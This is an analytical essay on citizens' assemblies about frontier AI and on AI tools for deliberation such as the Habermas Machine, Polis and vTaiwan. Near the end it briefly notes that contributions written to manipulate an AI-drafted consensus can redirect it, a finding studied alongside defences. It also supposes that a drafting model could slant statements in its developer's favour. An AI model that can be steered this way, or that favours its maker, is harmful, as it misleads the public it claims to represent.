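The most ambitious proposal, a global citizens' assembly, deals directly with severe risk. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Eleven days later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argued that such an assembly, independent of companies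 and governments, could help make a slowdown possible.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, yet a hunter who doubts the others will go for the hare. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead over rivals.

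Suppose a share of the stag is worth *S*, a hare is worth *h*, and a hunter who stays while somebody else leaves gets nothing. Staying makes sense if the chance that all the others stay is greater than *h*/*S*. If a share of the stag is worth four times as much as a hare, that chance must exceed 25 per cent. If there are four other hunters and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all four stay is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. A race can therefore continue even though everyone would prefer to slow down and thinks each rival will probably do so. If each hunter's chance of staying is 80 per cent, the chance that all four stay rises to 41 per cent, and staying is better.

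In this situation, a small increase in trust could end the race. Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. If the companies bring in the evaluators and set the thresholds they use, the evaluations can't reassure a rival government.

The argument fails if a government would rather dominate AI than share a safe slowdown, because it then has a reason to race even when it fully trusts its rivals. An assembly also can't inspect a data centre, so its assurances would depend on the evaluators' access. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to trust each other's members, who might face pressure at home. An assembly would be more useful for deciding what level of risk justifies a slowdown than for finding out whether anyone was cheating.

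Other proposals are more modest. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists some of the five options drawn up by Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public participation. They include an independent global assembly, a series of local dialogues around the world, adding AI to deliberations on other subjects, and having citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to build assemblies into the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and has published recommendations for the next meeting in July 2026. Climate policy provides a precedent. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people met online and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but it had no visible effect on the agreement.

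### Who accepts, and who sets the question

Only one in 40 of the people invited by letter in Switzerland volunteered. The volunteers were more likely than other survey respondents to have a degree, and less likely to be on the political right (6.8 per cent of volunteers, compared with 11.2 per cent of other respondents). Choosing members carefully can correct differences like these, but only for traits that were measured. The share on the right rose to 8.1 per cent in the final group. The Swiss organisers suspected that people who felt they knew little about AI had ignored the letter, and those people's views may differ most from the volunteers' views.

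Defenders reply that elections and public consultations attract an even less typical group. Neblo and colleagues (2010) also found that young people, people on low incomes and people fed up with party politics were unusually willing to deliberate when invited. That makes the bias smaller than critics expect, but the remaining bias is still a reason to prefer larger groups and to publish how volunteers differed from everyone else, as the Swiss did.

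The organisers' influence is a more serious problem. The EPFL AI Center hosted the Swiss assembly, funded it together with a foundation, and supplied its main expert. In one proposal, the members called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the examples. They rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice the absence of an expert they have never heard of. The same 40 people could have made different proposals if they had heard from a speaker who thought advanced AI might escape human control.

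Organisers can remedy this by putting rival interests on the committee that picks the experts and by letting members call their own witnesses. The German-speaking region of Belgium goes further. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens there has chosen the subjects for new assemblies, so the government does not control the agenda alone.

### Whether anyone acts on the results in time

Governments often ignore assemblies' proposals or adopt only those that suit them. In 2020, the 150 members of France's climate convention made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The members later rated the government's follow-up 3.3 out of 10.

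A legal duty to respond to an assembly's recommendations would help. In German-speaking Belgium, the parliament has to debate them and explain any rejections. Politicians don't have to agree with the assembly, and probably shouldn't have to, since voters can remove them but not the assembly.

Politicians also face little public demand for assemblies on AI. A British petition for an urgent one with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Experts and activists seem keener. An Edinburgh report that followed a one-day event with 99 people called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

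Assemblies are also slow compared with AI development. In Belgium, four and a half months passed between the first letters and the presentation of the results, not counting preparation. Anthropic released two new generations of its models between September and November 2026 alone. An assembly can't usefully advise on whether to release a particular model unless its members have already met and learned the basics.

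But the acceptable level of risk does not change with each model. An assembly could decide in advance how strong the evidence of safety must be, or what should trigger a pause, and leave regulators to apply those standards. A standing assembly whose members serve for a year could respond within weeks. Taiwan also went from discussion to law in four months, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act.

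### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that assemblies could weaken democracy even if they are well run and governments follow their advice. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that deliberation can undermine an assembly's claim to speak for the public. That claim depends on the members resembling the public, which they do when they arrive. But deliberation is meant to let them change their minds, and the more they do so, the less their opinions resemble everyone else's.

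If a government then adopts the assembly's recommendations, people who never heard the arguments have to accept a decision they may disagree with. They didn't elect the assembly's members and can't vote them out. Lafont calls this "blind deference" and argues that it treats most citizens as people to govern rather than convince. The policy may also fail in practice, because a public that hasn't changed its mind can resist it or elect a government that reverses it. For example, 60 well-informed members might agree on strict limits on AI that millions of users would see only as an attack on a tool they like.

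Defenders answer that everyone already defers to parliaments, courts and juries. Lafont can reply that voters control parliaments, at least loosely, and that courts have to apply the laws parliaments make. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren (2012) offer a better answer. They argue that people can use an assembly as a trusted source of information without having to obey it. People can decide how much weight to give its advice by asking whether its members had anything to gain and whether they agreed with one another. An assembly would then serve as a cue, which would be useful on AI because the positions of companies and famous scientists are hard to interpret.

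Since 2010, panels of about 20 randomly selected Oregon voters have studied some of the state's ballot measures and written a page of findings, with arguments for and against, that goes to every household with a voter. John Gastil and colleagues found that reading the page could increase voters' knowledge and change how they intended to vote. The public still makes the decision, and people who distrust the panel can ignore its findings. In 2019, Demoscan, the association that designed the Swiss assembly on AI, tried a similar method in the town of Sion before a nationwide vote on affordable housing.

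Irish voters have not deferred blindly to citizens' assemblies either. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended legal abortion in 2017, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In 2024, after another assembly recommended changes to the constitution's language on family and care, voters rejected the government's amendments by more than two to one. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the vote was not a clear verdict on the assembly, but voters plainly felt free to reject changes that an assembly had prompted.

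Lafont has no objection to assemblies that alert the public to a problem or challenge a government's actions. Her argument is strongest against giving assemblies the power to make decisions, and so far those on AI have only given advice. But a recommendation can start a public debate only if the public hears about it. The Belgian organisers invited the press to all three weekends, but very few journalists came, and the assembly's members complained about this in their report.

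## AI tools that support public deliberation

An assembly gives a few dozen people time to think about AI but leaves out millions of others. Fishkin calls this problem a trilemma because it is hard for one process to include everyone, count everyone equally and have people think carefully. Elections achieve the first two aims, and deliberative polls achieve the last two. Some researchers hope that AI could achieve all three by doing the work of facilitators, who read, summarise and reconcile what people say.

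### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI tool for public deliberation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

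1. Each member of a group of about five has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.

2. A language model trained for the task drafts many statements that try to express the group's common ground.

3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.

4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful drafts. The members then rank those themselves.

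5. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, again in private. The two models use these to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other.

The voting rule in step 4 can decide which statement wins. Suppose three members rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Under the Schulze method, one of the rules the system can use, A wins because three of the five members prefer it to either alternative. Under a rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B would win by 7 points to 6. Two members rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so choosing between the rules means deciding how much to protect a minority.

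Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better. The machine's statements were about 20 per cent longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

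Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

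Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so reading other views does not explain the gain. But an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won. The procedure may therefore matter more than the AI, whose main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

In 2023 the researchers also held a virtual assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no experts, and the system does not check facts, so these shifts are not evidence that people learned anything about prisons or asylum.

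These early results come from a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Newer models write much better, but replacing the system with an ordinary chatbot might not improve the results. In the researchers' own comparison, their specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model.

### From five people to thousands

Later work has consisted more of argument than of trials. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe problems that DeepMind's researchers still have to solve. A statement that thousands of people can endorse may be short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions behind it. The paper suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables,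 and finally among the ten groups. People could check the statement from their own table.

This plan could lose minority views from one round to the next. Suppose 30 per cent of the 1,000 hold a view and the lottery assigns them to tables at random. They will be a majority at only about 5 of the 100 tables. If each table's statement reflected only its majority, the view would almost disappear after the first round, so the plan depends on every table's statement recording its dissent.

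AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-facilitated assembly could therefore under-represent the people most worried about the technology, which would be a serious flaw if the assembly were discussing AI.

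Attention is an even harder limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI makes the mediator faster but does not reduce how much participants have to read and write. If each weekend of the Belgian assembly involved 14 hours of work, its 60 members spent about 2,500 hours in all. In the same total time, 2,500 people could each spend an hour with the Habermas Machine, which is enough for three questions but leaves no time for expert evidence. *Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the people represented would learn little from a debate they had not joined.

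### Polis and Taiwan

Polis, a platform for mapping opinions, reaches thousands of people by requiring less of each participant. People write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those written by others, but they cannot reply to each other. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the software then groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that have support in every group.

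One of Polis's measures scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose 90 per cent of a group of 800 people and 10 per cent of a group of 200 support a statement. Overall, 74 per cent agree with it, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 65 per cent support in both groups scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, so Polis would rank it higher even though fewer people agree with it.

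Taiwan has used Polis at national level for longer than any other country, through a consultation process called vTaiwan. According to the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, the first test, in August 2015, concerned the ride-hailing company Uber. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) recounts that the organisers first gave the people affected information about the issue. On Polis, participants initially split into two opposing camps, but as more statements arrived, some won support from both. Audrey Tang took these statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. New regulations followed, including one that let taxis booked through an app be colours other than yellow. By 2023 vTaiwan had dealt with dozens of issues and involved more than 200,000 people.

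*Conversation Networks* (2025) considers the facilitated meetings before and after the Polis vote as vital as the software, because the earlier meetings produced better statements and the later ones produced practical proposals. People also knew Uber from experience, which is not true of tests for dangerous AI abilities.

vTaiwan has since turned to AI. In a field study that *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports, participants discussed the five statements about AI governance that had most divided an earlier Polis vote. An index of consensus rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on whether developers must answer for harm their AI causes, and from 0.41 to 0.43 on whether governments should stop AI reinforcing stereotypes. These are small gains, and more consensus does not necessarily mean better judgement.

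Larger projects have mostly measured participation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reports that the German political movement Aufstehen attracted 33,547 people to its version of Polis, who expressed more than two million opinions. That is about 60 per person. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future, and Google's AI helped to summarise the results. Participants proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, so the average participant voted on only about 3 per cent of the ideas.

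Voting on 60 or even 130 short statements is very different from weighing a long argument. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that engineers have built "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". That is a fair criticism of Polis on its own, but in Taiwan's Uber case, negotiators used the survey to see where a deal was possible and did the deliberating themselves.

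### The case for using AI at scale

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support public debate by asking people to reflect before they post, summarising thousands of contributions, and keeping discussion civil. Human facilitators do these jobs well but cost too much for tens of thousands of participants, whereas AI adds little cost per person. They also argue that AI should leave people free to make up their own minds, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support active citizens without replacing them.

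Most of the supporting evidence comes from tests of single features. In an experiment by Enríquez, an AI asked people to explain the reasons for their views without giving them new information. They then took less extreme positions and felt as much in control of their opinions as people in the other groups. The change came from considering other perspectives rather than from the quality of their arguments. The result is useful for reducing hostility but gives little reason to expect that such a tool would help people follow a technical argument. In a 2025 trial on the platform adhocracy+, recommending other people's comments to users increased participation and made the discussion seem better to them.

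Enríquez and colleagues concede that their evidence shows what parts of such a system can do in carefully designed settings, and that nobody has shown these parts work reliably elsewhere. They also have a stake in the idea, since Pei helped build deliberation.io, one of the platforms the paper recommends.

### Tools that check claims and arguments

AI could also improve debate by checking what people read. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five possible tools. One would attach notes to misleading claims anywhere online, as Community Notes does on X. A note appears there only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. The other four would highlight misleading rhetoric and misquoted sources, keep track records of public figures, test AI models for bias and flattery, and trace any claim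 to its original evidence.

For AI policy, the tracing and highlighting tools look most useful. A tool that compared a news story with a company's report could flag any condition on a test result that the story left out. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading, or about 30 pages, might take three million tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. At the same rates, checking Anthropic's 186-page risk report would cost from about $6 to perhaps a couple of thousand dollars. That is too much for most voters but very little for a regulator or newspaper, which could share the result with everyone.

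Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people publish. A company has less reason to exaggerate if it knows readers will see its exaggerations flagged. This would help even voters who never read a long document, because the summaries that reach them would be more accurate.

However, Forethought doubts that most people care enough to seek out such tools, so it suggests building them into browsers and social media, or aiming them at experts such as journalists and legislators' staff. Experts seem the better audience for AI policy because they already have a reason to check technical claims, while platforms that make money from attention may not want to warn users about their most gripping posts.

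Trust could be a problem even if people adopt the tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that an early but mediocre tool could become so familiar that better ones cannot displace it. AI is also hard to improve where nobody can easily check its answers. Tests can show that a program is wrong, but people may find a misleading analysis of an argument enlightening. These tools might therefore become excellent at spotting false quotations long before anyone could trust them to judge a safety case.

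### Minority views

An AI that summarises public opinion may leave out minority views, but the Habermas Machine gave them at least proportionate weight on average. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up an average of 29 per cent of members. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques.

Ordinary language models do worse than the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on summarising 3,000 opinions on ten questions, and found that they systematically under-represented minority positions. The order in which the models received the opinions also affected the summaries. The comparison is imperfect because the Habermas Machine was specially trained and dealt with much smaller groups. But its participants could also object to a draft, and their objections changed the result.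 Letting participants object is therefore the safeguard with the best evidence, though that evidence comes only from groups of five.

Having another AI check the summary is a poor substitute for human judgment. When general-purpose models rated summaries, their scores never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4. A model trained on several thousand human ratings reached about 0.48, which is still far too weak to certify that a summary is fair.

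### Agreement without understanding

Some critics think the Habermas Machine pursues the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an objection by a scholar named Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the debate.

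People can still endorse the same words and mean different things. Nearly everyone might accept the statement "Companies should test powerful AI models thoroughly before release", but some would expect independent inspectors and others would let companies design their own tests. The agreed statement would omit this unresolved disagreement, which matters for writing a law.

The 2024 experiments could not detect this, because they measured endorsement and opinions but not knowledge. Organisers could brief participants and test what they have learned, as deliberative polls often do. They could also ask people what a statement would require a company to do. Widely different answers would suggest that people agree on the statement's wording but not on what it requires.

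### Fake participants

Fake accounts are a particular danger to platforms that anyone can join. The rule that protects minorities on Polis could help an attacker. If 200 fake accounts voted alike, the software might treat them as a separate group. Their votes against a statement that 65 per cent of each of the two real groups supported would then cut its score from 0.42 to almost zero. A company could do this to block a popular proposal for regulation without persuading anyone.

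Some platforms check identities but let people post under a pseudonym, and most limit how much each person can contribute. Choosing participants by lottery is safer because an attacker cannot create invitations, but it gives up the openness that made the platform attractive. None of these measures stops real people from submitting text designed to manipulate the AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) shows that strategically written contributions can redirect an AI-drafted consensus, and tests defences that combine detecting such text with training the model further.

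### The developers' conflict of interest

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and Google is one of the companies strict AI laws would bind. If governments used such a system to consult the public on those laws, the statements people vote on would be drafted by a tool made by a company subject to the laws. The training data could also slant the drafts without anyone intending it, as it can with a chatbot's answers.

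Tessler and colleagues looked for slant and, in the virtual assembly, found no clear link between the side the statements favoured and the way people's opinions moved. The estimate was positive but small enough to be due to chance. None of the nine questions was about AI regulation, so the test does not cover the subject on which Google has most at stake.

Companies have also consulted the public about their own products. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They then trained an experimental model on the results. This gave participants some influence over the model's behaviour, but the company chose the question.

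Forethought proposes a "flip test" for bias of this kind. A tester would give a model the same opinions about a safety law twice, once naming the model's own developer as the company that must comply and once naming a rival, and compare the statements the model writes. Anyone with access to the model could run the test cheaply. It would miss a bias in favour of the whole AI industry unless the tester also substituted a company from another industry, such as a drug manufacturer. Reber's research project is meant to test language models for political bias before civic platforms rely on them.

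A stronger safeguard would be for a public body to choose the question, run the system itself and publish the opinions and drafts, so that outsiders could repeat the process with other models. Parts of this already exist. DeepMind has released the questions and data from its experiments, and anyone can inspect the code that Polis uses to group voters. But open code does not limit the convener's power over the debate. *It Takes Three to Converse*, which examined 119 Polis conversations, found that conveners and developers, as well as participants, shaped the conversations.
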